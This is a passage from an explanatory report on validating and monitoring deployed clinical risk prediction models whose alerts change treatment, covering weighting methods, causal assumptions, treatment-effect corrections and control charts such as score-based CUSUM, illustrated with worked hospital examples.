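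*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that analysts can safely exclude treated patients only if treatment has no association with other factors that affect the outcome. Alerts are designed to create that association by prompting treatment for patients at high predicted risk. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem of a changed patient mix by tracking calibration among untreated patients. This works if doctors' treatment choices depend only on recorded information, or if the bias from those choices stays constant over time.

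### Weighting the untreated patients

Inverse probability weighting adjusts the untreated patients to match the original mix of all patients. The analyst first estimates each patient's propensity, the probability that someone with the same recorded characteristics gets the treatment, usually with a logistic regression fitted to the hospital's own records. The analyst then drops the treated patients and gives each untreated patient a weight of 1 / (1 − propensity), so that those who were more likely to be treated count for more.

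Among the thousand patients, a flagged patient's propensity for treatment is 160/200, or 0.8, so each untreated flagged patient gets a weight of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. Unflagged patients have a propensity of zero and a weight of 1. After weighting, the 40 untreated flagged patients count as 200, and their 16 events count as 80. Adding the 40 events among unflagged patients gives 120, and every measure returns to its value in the right-hand column of the table.

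The corrected figures are less certain than they look because they come from only 40 flagged patients. A PPV of 40% measured in 40 patients has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 55%. With 200 patients, the interval would be about 33% to 47%.

The method estimates the untreated risk, which in this example equals the usual-care risk. In the earlier example, where the untreated risk was 48% and the usual-care risk was 40%, it would give 48%. A team therefore has to decide which risk it wants to estimate before it computes any weights.

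### When doctors leave the safer patients untreated

Weighting assumes conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients who look alike in the records, who gets treated is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. Doctors break this assumption whenever they choose treatment based on something they can see that isn't in the records.

Suppose that, if untreated, half of the 200 flagged patients have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk. Doctors can partly tell the two groups apart at the bedside, and they treat 90 of the higher-risk patients and 70 of the lower-risk patients. That leaves 10 higher-risk and 30 lower-risk patients untreated, with 6 events in each group. Weighting all 40 by 5 to represent all 200 turns their 12 events into 60, so the estimated PPV is 30% when the true figure is 40%.

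The analyst can correct this if a nurse recorded whatever the doctor noticed. The sicker patients then have a propensity of 0.9 and a weight of 10, and the safer ones have a propensity of 0.7 and a weight of about 3.3. After weighting, there are 60 events among the sicker patients and 20 among the safer ones, which gives the true total of 80. The variables used for the weights therefore need to include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, whether or not the risk model uses it.

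If the doctors are better at judging which patients are sicker, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose they treat all 100 sicker patients and 60 of the 100 safer ones. The 40 untreated patients are all safer ones and have 8 events, so the weighted PPV is 20%. This is further from the true PPV than the raw PPV of 22%, which uses the uncorrected outcomes of all 200 flagged patients. A quality team would conclude that the model predicts twice the real risk.

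Doctors' choices about whom to treat can also bias the figures the other way. If the 40 untreated patients were people whom staff thought too ill to benefit, all with a 60% risk, the weighted PPV would be 60% and the model would seem to underestimate risk.

No test on the same records can confirm exchangeability, because the assumption concerns what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Of the 200 flagged patients in the original example, 16 had an event without treatment, 24 had no event without treatment, and 160 were treated. If none of those 160 would have had an event without treatment, the true PPV is 8%, and if all of them would have, it is 88%. Assuming that the treatment never causes an event raises the lower limit to 24%, because the 32 treated patients who had events would have had them anyway. Only the exchangeability assumption narrows the remaining range,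 24% to 88%, to the single figure of 40%.

### When there is nobody left to weight

Positivity is the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If staff treat all 200 flagged patients, the propensity is 1 and the weight would be 1 divided by zero. The records still show a 5% event rate among the 800 unflagged patients, but they contain no untreated flagged patients to reweight. In the previous example, staff treated all of the sicker hundred, so positivity failed for that group and even a perfect record of what the doctor noticed would not have helped.

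A near-failure is also a problem. If staff treat 198 of the 200, each of the two remaining patients has a weight of 100. Together they can have zero, one or two events, so the estimated PPV can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Analysts sometimes limit extreme weights to keep the estimate stable, but this brings back the original bias. With a limit of 20, the two patients represent only 40 flagged patients, and the estimated event rate is again 6.7% on average.

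Feng and colleagues note in their study of a readmission model that positivity is more likely to fail the more accurate the model is. Doctors who find that the alerts are usually right will act on more of them, which leaves fewer untreated patients to learn from. The table shows how many flagged patients a hospital would need to estimate a PPV of 40% to within 10 percentage points, even if exchangeability held.

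| Share of flagged patients treated | Weight of each untreated one | Flagged patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | About 180 |
| 80% | 5 | About 460 |
| 95% | 20 | About 1,840 |
| 99% | 100 | About 9,200 |

At CHARTWatch's rate of 2.6 alerts a day, 9,200 alerts would take nearly ten years to accumulate. Exchangeability is probably also less plausible when staff treat almost every flagged patient. If they treat half, many of the untreated may have missed treatment because the ward was busy, but if they treat 99%, the few exceptions are likely to be people who refused, people who were dying, or people whose doctor had an unusually strong reason not to treat them.

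Weights can also become outdated as staff's trust in the model changes over time. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues note that TREWS users' earlier experience with the system affected how likely they were to respond to an alert. Suppose analysts learn the weight of 5 while staff are treating 80% of flagged patients, but staff later treat 90%. Only 20 flagged patients then remain untreated, with 8 events, and multiplying by the old weight gives 40. Sensitivity appears to fall from 67% to 50%, although the only change is that staff trust the model more.

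A hospital that changes its alert threshold may accidentally create some of the missing comparison patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% predicted risk, who is treated when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Whether patients at that risk are treated then depends more on the policy change and less on the doctor's judgement. The method calculates the risk each version of the model would have given every patient, then compares treated and untreated patients at the same risk. This works only for patients whose risk falls between the old and new thresholds, so it provides little evidence about those at highest risk, who trigger the alert under both.

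### Adding back the events that treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the alert prevented and adding them back, which does not rely on finding untreated flagged patients after deployment. In the thousand patients, the treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and the alert leads staff to treat 160 more people, so it prevents 32 events. The record contains 48 events in the flagged group. Adding the 32 prevented events gives 80, which brings the PPV back to 40%.

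In general, let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of all patients who receive the treatment before and after deployment, and let d₀ and d₁ be the average change in risk that the treatment causes in those who receive it. The model's effect on the overall event rate is

Δ = d₁q₁ − d₀q₀,

and the corrected PPV is the observed PPV minus Δ divided by the share of patients flagged. Here Δ is −0.20 × 0.16, or −0.032, and the corrected PPV is 0.24 + 0.032/0.20, or 0.40. Subtracting the old treatments means that the result refers to usual care.

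The calculation works even if staff treat all 200 flagged patients, as long as the treatment's effect is already known. Ansari and colleagues argue that this effect often stays the same when a hospital installs a model, so analysts can estimate it once, from records made before or after installation. An outside estimate of the effect would let analysts identify which of the five explanations listed earlier for the same 20% event rate is correct.

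In the worked example, though, none of the flagged patients received the treatment before the alert was introduced, so the hospital could not estimate the treatment's effect from its old records. A randomised trial could provide the estimate if its patients resembled those the alert flags. Where old records do include treated patients, the analyst must again assume exchangeability, because doctors usually treat sicker people, which can make the treatment look useless or harmful. If this confounding hides the entire benefit, the estimated effect is zero and the correction changes nothing.

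Ansari and colleagues show that, if the bias in the estimated effect is the same before and after deployment, the error in the PPV is that bias multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert. In the example, overestimating the benefit by 5 percentage points puts the PPV off by 4 percentage points. They add that the error should be close to zero for resources such as intensive-care beds, because when the unit is full, the alert can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. This depends on the bias staying the same, which seems doubtful when the alert's purpose is to change which patients doctors choose.

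The researchers tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the alert raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, including when a new biomarker also led to more treatment. But the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see, so the test confirms that the algebra is right when exchangeability holds but leaves out the problem most likely to make the method fail on a ward.

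The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient and a model that influences care only through its alerts. CHARTWatch meets the first condition but not the other two, because it recalculates risk every hour and nurses' assignments depend on its risk groups.

### Predicting the risk under each option

All of these corrections come after the model is built, and they are for a model that gives one number without specifying the treatment assumed. Sperrin and colleagues wanted developers to specify it when they build the model, by predicting what will happen if the clinician does not intervene and under each alternative. This approach is called prediction under interventions. For a flagged patient in the running example, such a model would give two risks, 40% without the treatment and 20% with it.

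A model of this kind is easier to monitor because the alert changes how many patients get the treatment, but not the risk under each option. Analysts can check each prediction against the patients who followed that option, weighted to represent all patients. Among the flagged patients in the example, 16 of the 40 untreated and 32 of the 160 treated had events, which matches both predictions. If the event rate later rose among treated patients but stayed the same among untreated patients, the team would first suspect a problem with the treatment rather than with the prediction of untreated risk.

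As Sperrin and colleagues warned, developers cannot get a patient's risks with and without treatment just by adding treatment as another input. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) gives an example. The PREDICT model, built on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes blood-pressure medication among its inputs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it estimates a risk of 15%. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. This happens because people on the medication tend to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no input for that history, so the medication acts as a marker of it. The lower estimate is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking the medication.

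Monitoring such a model against recorded outcomes makes the mistake worse. Ansari and colleagues point out that this kind of input raises the predicted risk of patients who receive treatment, while the treatment lowers their observed risk, so the gap between prediction and outcome grows.

Building a model only on untreated people fails for the same reason. If PREDICT had been built that way, it would still have given the woman a risk of about 11%, because the people in its data would have been healthier than she is. Models built only on treated people are also common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 observational studies of models that predict outcomes on ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received it, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should. EuroSCORE was likewise built only on people who had heart surgery, so it can't give the risk of going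 without.

As described earlier, ignoring treatment altogether makes promptly treated patients look low-risk. A well-known model of deaths from pneumonia predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that score would have removed the care that had probably lowered their risk. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to help decide who should start statins, was developed without accounting for statins that people began taking during the study. Some people may have a low score because similar people in the study started treatment in time. Sperrin and colleagues call this pattern "treatment drop-in".

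Prediction under interventions needs much more data than an ordinary risk model. Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to define the moment of the decision and to align eligibility, treatment and the start of follow-up with it. Developers also need to know when each patient started and stopped treatment and which variables influenced those choices, with data on those variables, including any that changed over time. These variables need not be inputs to the finished model. For example, a nurse's note that a patient looked worse could be used only to calculate the weights that adjust for treatment choices. The predictors should be measured before treatment, since a blood pressure taken after fluids are given already reflects their effect.

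Trial data make it simpler to estimate the risk under each treatment option, because randomisation balances the groups and ordinary prediction methods can then be used. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees. When participants drop out or stop taking their tablets, the estimates again depend on causal assumptions.

Checking long-term predictions is harder than checking a single decision on a ward, because people can start treatment at any time. Suppose a model predicts a person's five-year risk without statins, and the person starts taking them in year three. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) compares dropping everyone who ever started statins with artificial censoring, which follows each person until they depart from the treatment plan being studied and then gives more weight to similar people who have kept to it. The weights are recalculated as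 people's measurements change, so they can reflect a rise in cholesterol that prompts a prescription.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* instead reconstructs when each event would have happened without the drug. Suppose, for illustration, that statins cut the rate of heart attacks by a quarter, and a person starts them after one year and has a heart attack at six. Five years on the drug carry as much risk as three and three-quarter years off it, so the reconstructed heart attack comes at four years and nine months. Because this falls within five years, a high five-year risk prediction that looked wrong now looks right. Like Ansari's correction, this method adds back the risk that treatment removed, and it depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect.

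### Tests that nobody ordered

Some alerts remove labels from the record without affecting anyone's health. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studies label selection, in which the hospital knows the outcome for only some of the patients the model scored. Its main example is an alert that advises doctors not to order a blood test when the model predicts the result with high confidence. If a doctor agrees, the prediction may well be right, but no result is recorded to confirm it, and the remaining labels come from the cases the model predicted with the least confidence.

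The researchers first simulated 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, then hid labels in different ways.

| Labels that remain | AUC | PPV | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are hard to predict | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are easy to predict | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
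| Every non-event, half of the events | 0.84 | 61% | Overestimates risk |
| Every event, half of the non-events | 0.84 | 86% | Underestimates risk |

When the missing labels depend on patients' recorded features, the measured AUC is wrong but measured calibration remains accurate. The reverse is true when they depend on the outcome itself. The 840 untreated patients fit the first pattern, with an O:E ratio of 1.0 and an AUC that has fallen from 0.77 to 0.63. A team that sees the AUC fall while calibration holds should therefore check which patients are missing from the data before concluding that the model has deteriorated.

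Corbin and colleagues recovered the true figures in every row by weighting each remaining label by the inverse of its chance of being recorded. They knew those chances because they had set them. A hospital would have to estimate them. In the last two rows, it would need to know how often events go unrecorded, and it lacks that information.

The researchers then used real records from Stanford, with 60,000 orders for each of three blood tests (haematocrit, troponin I and sodium). They trained a model for each test on orders from 2015 to 2018 and simulated its deployment on 10,000 orders from 2020. The AUC calculated from the remaining labels was as much as 20% too low, which they say could lead a hospital to scrap a successful tool. The bias fell when nearly every order triggered an alert, because most of the remaining labels then came from a small random sample in which the simulation had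 suppressed the alert, and that sample was representative.

The researchers considered estimating how often doctors accept the advice and weighting by that, but rejected this because acceptance probably depends on things missing from the record. They instead use the random sample of orders whose alerts the computer suppressed. If it suppresses 5% of alerts, each of those orders gets a weight of 20. The weighted AUC matched the true one at every alert threshold they tried, though the estimates became less precise as the suppressed share shrank. This method relies on randomisation, which a later section covers, instead of the exchangeability assumption.

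### Easier substitutes for the missing outcome

Hospitals that lack the data or the statisticians for these methods may look for a simpler measure. They could count everyone who received the treatment as having had the event, assuming the doctor had good reason to treat. They could also track how many patients have the event instead of the model's accuracy, or leave every patient who triggered an alert out of the evaluation.

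The table applies each of these to the thousand patients. Staff treat 160 of the 200 flagged patients, and choose those 160 without regard to risk. In the first column of results, the model is correct. In the second, it has decayed, and flagged patients have a true untreated risk of 20%, half of what it predicts.

| Measure | Model correct | Model predicts twice the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, counting treatment as the event | 88% | 84% |
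| Events among all 1,000 patients | 88 | 64 |
| Event rate, leaving out alerted patients | 5% | 5% |
| PPV among untreated flagged patients | 40% | 20% |

Counting treatment as the event mostly measures how often clinicians follow the alerts. Each of the 160 treated patients counts as a correct alert, whether or not they were ever in danger, so the result is 88%, the same figure that came from assuming all of them would have had the event. A model that flagged patients with a true risk of only 5% would still score 81%. The label is more defensible for treatments that doctors give only after separate evidence of disease, such as surgery after a scan, because the alert alone can't produce the label.

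A hospital can track events to see whether its patients are doing better, which matters more than accuracy, but events are a poor measure of the model's performance. In the table, the decayed model has fewer events because the patients it flags are less ill. Ansari and colleagues also caution that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians distrust an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer, and may improve because of the season or a change in practice. Even a large effect can be hard to detect, as the wide interval in CHARTWatch's comparison with other wards shows.

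Excluding alerted patients removes the outcomes the alert changed, but it also removes any evidence about the patients the hospital most wants to help. The method can still detect some failures. If the event rate among unflagged patients rose from 5% to 8%, for example, the model would be missing high-risk patients it would previously have flagged. Detecting this requires no causal assumption except that the alert affects only the care of flagged patients. However, the method can't detect whether the model has started flagging the wrong patients.

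## Control charts that allow for treatment

The corrections described so far apply to a fixed set of records, but a hospital that monitors a model has to keep judging it as new patients arrive. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests every month whether the model's accuracy has changed, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm over five years even if the accuracy never changes.

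Control charts, which engineers developed for factories, are designed for repeated checking. A team starts with a null hypothesis that states precisely what "still working" means, such as "40% of flagged patients would have the event without treatment". After each patient, the computer updates a chart statistic that tends to grow when the null hypothesis is false. The chart raises an alarm the first time this statistic exceeds a control limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm.

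### A running sum of errors

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. Suppose it tracks the flagged patients in the thousand-patient example whom staff have left untreated. The model gives each of them a 40% risk, but it has decayed and their true risk is 20%. After each patient, the chart adds the predicted risk to a running total and subtracts 1 if the event occurred, so the total rises by 0.4 for a patient without the event and falls by 0.6 for a patient with it. If the total drops below zero, the chart resets it to zero. Without the reset, a long run of underestimates could build up a negative total that hides later decay.

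| Patient | Event | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.6 | 0 (reset from −0.2) |
| 3 | No | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | No | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | No | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Yes | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | No | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | No | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | No | +0.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | No | +0.4 | 2.2 |

With a control limit of 2.0, the chart raises an alarm at the tenth patient. That limit is far too low for real use, because even with a correct model the chart would cross it by chance after about 27 patients on average. Raising the limit to 15 extends this to about 1,000 patients, but the chart then takes about 75 patients to detect the decayed model, or about 145 if the true risk had fallen only to 30%. A second chart, which adds the outcome and subtracts the prediction, can run alongside the first to detect a model that underestimates risk.

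These counts include only untreated patients. If staff treat 80% of flagged patients, the hospital needs 375 alerts to observe 75 untreated patients, which would take nearly five months at CHARTWatch's rate of 2.6 alerts a day.

Including the treated patients would speed this up, but it can cause a false alarm. In the example where staff treat 160 of the 200 flagged patients, 24% of the flagged group has the event even though the model is correct. The sum then rises by an average of 0.16 per patient and crosses the limit of 15 after about 95 alerts. A team could lower the expected rate to 24%, but that figure is right only while staff keep treating the same share of patients.

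Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, tested a naive chart of this general kind, which tracked the overall share of patients a model misclassified. In their simulation, the model stayed the same, but clinicians began to follow its predictions much more closely after the first 200 patients. The chart raised far more false alarms than it should have.

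### Tracking outcomes at each predicted risk

Feng and colleagues propose a chart that uses only patients who received standard care, without the additional treatment. It tracks how often those patients have the event at each predicted risk.

This works because the PPV and calibration can stay correct when treatment removes high-risk patients from the data, as they did among the 840 untreated patients in the previous section. Both are conditional measures, meaning they describe how often the outcome occurs among patients with a given model output. A chart can therefore track them without weights, which a hospital would have to re-estimate whenever clinicians' trust in the model changed.

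The chart still needs an assumption about which patients clinicians leave untreated, and Feng and colleagues prove that either of two assumptions is enough. One is conditional exchangeability given the predicted risk alone, which holds if clinicians decide whom to treat based only on the prediction. If clinicians also consider age, for example, the team can add age to the chart, which then tracks whether the model is calibrated at each age.

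The other assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows clinicians to use information that isn't in the records. It requires only that the resulting error stay the same over time. At each predicted risk q, the error is

h(q) = (untreated risk of all patients at q) − (event rate of the untreated patients at q).

Suppose a quarter of the patients with a 40% score have a worrying sign that only a doctor at the bedside can see. Without treatment, the risk is 70% for patients with the sign and 30% for the rest, which averages 40%. Doctors treat everyone with the sign and half of the others, so 30% of the untreated patients have the event. If the untreated risk later falls by 10 percentage points for everyone, the rate among untreated patients falls from 30% to 20%. The chart's estimate of untreated risk is 10 points too low both before and after the fall, so it measures the change correctly.

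The error can stay constant even when doctors treat more patients. If they come to trust the alert and treat 90% of the patients without the sign, the untreated patients still all lack the sign, and 30% of them still have the event. Feng and colleagues give a general version of this case, in which an unrecorded finding always leads to treatment and does not otherwise affect the decision.

The assumption can fail if doctors weigh such a finding less rigidly. In the previous section, doctors treated 90 of 100 sicker patients and 70 of 100 safer ones, and the 40 untreated patients had an event rate of 30%. If doctors later treat 98 and 82, the event rate among the 20 untreated patients falls to 24%. The chart would show a fall in risk even though only the doctors' behavior had changed.

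Assuming time-constant bias also gives the team less information than assuming exchangeability. The chart can then detect a change in the model's calibration since monitoring began, but not whether the model was well calibrated to start with.

### The statistic and its limits

The simple CUSUM above assumes the model was perfectly calibrated before it decayed. A hospital that installs a model built elsewhere can't assume this. Feng and colleagues therefore first estimate a baseline calibration curve from untreated patients in an initial period, when they assume the model has not yet decayed. For a patient with predicted risk q, this curve gives an expected risk p, which may differ from q.

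They call their chart a score-based CUSUM. The "score" here is a statistical term for the slope of the likelihood, and is unrelated to the patient's risk score. It measures how strongly one patient's outcome suggests that the baseline curve has shifted. With a logistic curve that has an intercept and a slope, each patient contributes two numbers, the error y − p and the same error multiplied by the predicted risk, (y − p)q, where y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The chart statistic after patient t is

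C(t) = max over s of ( |Σ(y − p)| + |Σ(y − p)q| ),

where each sum runs from patient s to patient t. Nobody knows when the change began, so the computer tries every possible starting point s and keeps the one that gives the largest total.

The first sum grows if events become more or less common overall. The second can detect changes that the first misses. For example, if risk rises among patients with low predictions and falls among those with high ones, the plain errors may cancel, but the errors multiplied by q will not. Because the formula uses absolute values, one chart detects both overestimation and underestimation.

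The computer refits the baseline curve as patients arrive, but calculates each patient's error from a curve fitted only to earlier patients. Otherwise, the patient's own outcome would pull the curve towards itself and make the error look too small.

The control limit comes from resampling. The computer takes the actual sequence of predicted risks among untreated patients and uses the baseline curve to simulate an outcome for each. Repeating this thousands of times produces histories in which, by construction, the model has not decayed. The limit is set just high enough that only a planned share of these histories cross it.

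Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 400 untreated patients and updates the chart after every 10. It can divide the 10% evenly among the 40 updates, so that 0.25% of the imaginary histories first cross the control limit at each update. With 2,000 histories, that is five per update, the minimum that Feng and colleagues used in their simulations.

The resampling starts from the patients whom staff left untreated, so the limit adjusts when that group changes. If clinicians begin to treat nearly everyone at high risk, the imaginary histories will also contain few high-risk patients. This controls false alarms without the positivity condition, but the chart may still miss a real change among high-risk patients because it has little information about them.

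### False alarms and retraining

In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the chart raised too many false alarms when the initial group of patients was small. The rate approached 10% as that group grew, even though the simulated clinicians changed their treatment habits halfway through. A hospital therefore has to collect enough untreated patients before it can monitor the model reliably, and has to assume that the model is stable in the meantime.

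Feng and colleagues also simulated models that retrained continually on new data. In a population that never changed, the chart's alarm rate was close to the 10% target when it measured changes in risk directly. The rate was higher when the chart measured changes in the log odds, a scale that exaggerates small differences near 0% and 100%. In an earlier preprint, they reported alarm rates above the target for boosted decision trees, at 19% on the risk scale and 24% on the log-odds scale. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the trees did not stay perfectly calibrated despite a correction after each update.

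When the simulated population changed, retraining could prevent or delay an alarm. After a small change, the retrained model often recovered before the chart had enough evidence for an alarm, and in the preprint the alarm rate fell below 50%. A large change was easier to detect, but the model took longer to recover from it. The preprint reports that retraining then delayed the median alarm by 80 patients, while the published version describes the delay as insignificant.

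A missed alarm is harmless if the model has already recovered. Retraining was also safer in these simulations than the retraining described earlier, at least where the models were trained only on untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment could not have changed. According to the preprint, a hospital must also use separate patients for retraining and monitoring, because a model tested on the same outcomes it was trained on can look better than it is. This leaves fewer patients for each purpose.

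### How trust delays detection

To study trust, Feng and colleagues made the chance of treatment depend on the predicted risk. With low trust, clinicians treated about half of patients whatever the prediction. With medium trust, the share treated equalled the predicted risk. With high trust, clinicians treated almost everyone above 50% and almost no one well below it. The coefficients in the paper imply these shares of untreated patients:

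| Predicted risk | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

In one set of simulations, the true risk changed most among patients with the highest predictions. Higher trust then substantially delayed detection, because it left few untreated outcomes among the patients for whom the model was failing. As the table shows, to observe 100 untreated patients with a 70% prediction, a hospital needs 200 patients under low trust, 333 under medium trust and more than 16,000 under high trust.

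A comparison chart that used inverse weights did even worse. The researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities, which no hospital would have, and it still never detected the change under high trust. The score-based chart did better than both this chart and a Bayesian alternative under low and medium trust, and about as well as the Bayesian chart under high trust.

High trust delayed detection only slightly when the risk changed as much among low-risk patients as among high-risk ones. Clinicians left nearly all the low-risk patients untreated, so the chart included many outcomes that reflected the change. In the preprint, higher trust may even have shortened the delay.

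The worse case is probably more relevant to hospitals, because they install alerts to change the care of high-risk patients, and overestimating risk in that group leads to unnecessary treatment. Feng and colleagues suggest warning clinicians against over-reliance on a model. That would help the chart only if some clinicians then left flagged patients untreated, which is a questionable goal if the treatment works. They also raise the possibility of randomly withholding recommendations from clinicians and gathering outcomes from the affected patients.

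In another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor, which violated the assumption that bias stays constant over time. In the worst case, this happened just when the model began to decay, and the chance of detecting the decay fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such timing unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had begun to fail. But a new drug or an epidemic can change both patients' risks and doctors' treatment decisions in the same week.

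### A replay of nausea records

Feng and colleagues also tested the chart on real records from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The outcome was nausea or vomiting after an operation, a common side effect of anaesthesia that doctors can reduce with antiemetic drugs. The researchers counted patients as treated if they received at least two of these drugs from a list.

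The model was a random forest trained on records from January 2018 to May 2019, using information available before the operation, such as age, sex, smoking and blood results. It was then kept unchanged, and the next 200 patients were used to set up the chart. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the accepted chance of a false alarm set at 20%.

The score-based and Bayesian charts both raised alarms in late 2020. According to the preprint, their statistics had begun to climb in May 2020, which suggests that the change began then and the charts took months to signal it. The researchers offer several explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave antiemetics, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and coronavirus infection had affected many patients' health.

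In a second run, the random forest was retrained after every 10 patients, and monitoring started in October 2020. Neither chart detected a change in calibration. The preprint reports that the AUC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic and that retraining raised it to 0.63, while the published version reports a rise from 0.54 to 0.59. According to the preprint, 40% of the patients were set aside for retraining and 60% for monitoring.

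This exercise replayed past records of anaesthetists who never saw the model's predictions, so the predictions could not have influenced their treatment decisions. It shows that the chart can run on real hospital data in which doctors treat some patients and not others, but it does not test the chart on outcomes that a model's own alerts have changed.

It also can't show whether the alarms were correct. The two charts used the same patients, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and each had a 20% chance of a false alarm. The result is valid only if treated and untreated patients are exchangeable given the predicted risk alone, which is hard to accept for a model with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.63. Such a model barely separates high-risk from low-risk patients, and anaesthetists may well have known more, for instance that a patient had been sick after an earlier operation. The change in antiemetic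 practice could also have changed which patients went without treatment at about the same time as the pandemic changed their risks, a combination that caused problems in the worst-case simulation.

### Six charts for a readmission model

The work on nausea considers one way of defining a model's failure. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition deserves as much thought as the correction for treatment. A team that wants to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model needs fast detection, so the measures used in the original validation study may not suit monitoring. The AUC, for example, is slow to register a change.

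Their example is the readmission model mentioned earlier. Before a patient goes home, the model predicts the risk of readmission both with a follow-up appointment after five days and without one. The researchers consider three definitions of acceptable performance:

- The average PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds.
- The PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds in each of several named subgroups.
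- The model is not over-confident for any kind of patient.

A prediction is over-confident if it is closer to 0% or 100% than the true risk is. A model that predicts 80% when the true risk is 65% is over-confident by 15 percentage points, and so is one that predicts 20% when the true risk is 35%. In symbols, for a predicted risk f and true risk P, the test requires

s(f − P) ≤ δ,

where s is +1 if f is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and δ is a small tolerance.

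The choice of 50% matters for hospital alerts, which often fire at much lower risks. In the thousand-patient example, the decayed model predicts 40% when the true risk is 20%. This serious error doesn't count as over-confidence under this definition, because both figures are below 50% and the true risk is further from it. A hospital with an alert threshold of 30% would probably want to use 30% instead of 50%.

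Each of the three definitions can be used with ordinary records, where clinicians choose the treatment, or with data in which the hospital assigns treatment at random. This gives six charts, which are valid under different conditions.

| What the chart checks | Clinicians choose the treatment | The hospital randomises the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Exchangeability, positivity, and a preliminary study of who gets treated | Known treatment probabilities, none of them zero |
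| PPV and NPV in subgroups | The same, plus a threshold for each subgroup | The same, plus a threshold for each subgroup |
| Over-confident predictions | Exchangeability | No causal assumption |

The charts for PPV and NPV need treatment probabilities because they weight patients by the inverse of those probabilities. The over-confidence chart adds up the gap between each patient's outcome and the prediction for the treatment that patient received, so it needs no weights or preliminary study. It also keeps working if clinicians' habits change. However, its statistic is harder to explain to a hospital committee than a fall in PPV.

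In the preprint, Feng and colleagues compared the six charts and a naive one that ignored the model's effect on treatment. They simulated up to 4,000 patients and introduced a sudden change in true risk after the first 500. The change was 10 or 20 percentage points and affected outcomes either with follow-up or without it. It applied to all patients, a subgroup that the charts tracked (40% of patients), or a subgroup that they did not track (35%). These combinations made twelve settings. The researchers set every chart's false-alarm rate at 10%.

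The naive chart, which does not correct for treatment, was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, but only because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use and dropped further after the change. In other settings it was among the slowest. A team that tested it only in a favorable setting could have concluded that correcting for treatment was unnecessary.

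The over-confidence chart was consistently the best at detecting a change, and its lead tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Averages dilute a problem that affects only some patients. If PPV shifts by 20 points for a third of the patients a model flags, the average PPV shifts by less than 7 points. Tracking subgroups beat tracking the averages only in some cases, depending on how widespread the change was and whether the team had named the right subgroup in advance.

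The over-confidence chart's sensitivity can also lead to false alarms. The chart tests whether predictions are right for every kind of patient, and few models meet that standard even when new. If a model has always predicted 85% for a small group whose true risk is 70%, the chart may raise an alarm although nothing has changed. The team would then search for the cause of a decline that never happened. Feng and colleagues suggest that using this chart with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for the readmission model, but note that the hospital may need to recalibrate the model first.

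### When randomising treatment helped

Randomised treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients who had a follow-up appointment, and slowed it when the change affected patients without one.

Only patients who receive a treatment give a chart information about outcomes under that treatment. When the simulated clinicians chose freely, they sent more patients home without follow-up than with it, so data on outcomes without follow-up were plentiful. Randomisation moved some of these patients to follow-up, which provided more information about outcomes with follow-up and less about outcomes without it.

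The randomisation was also weighted towards whichever option the model recommended, but less strongly than the clinicians' choices were. If the model predicted that one option would lower the risk by 50 percentage points, clinicians chose it about 95% of the time, and the randomised scheme assigned it about 73% of the time.

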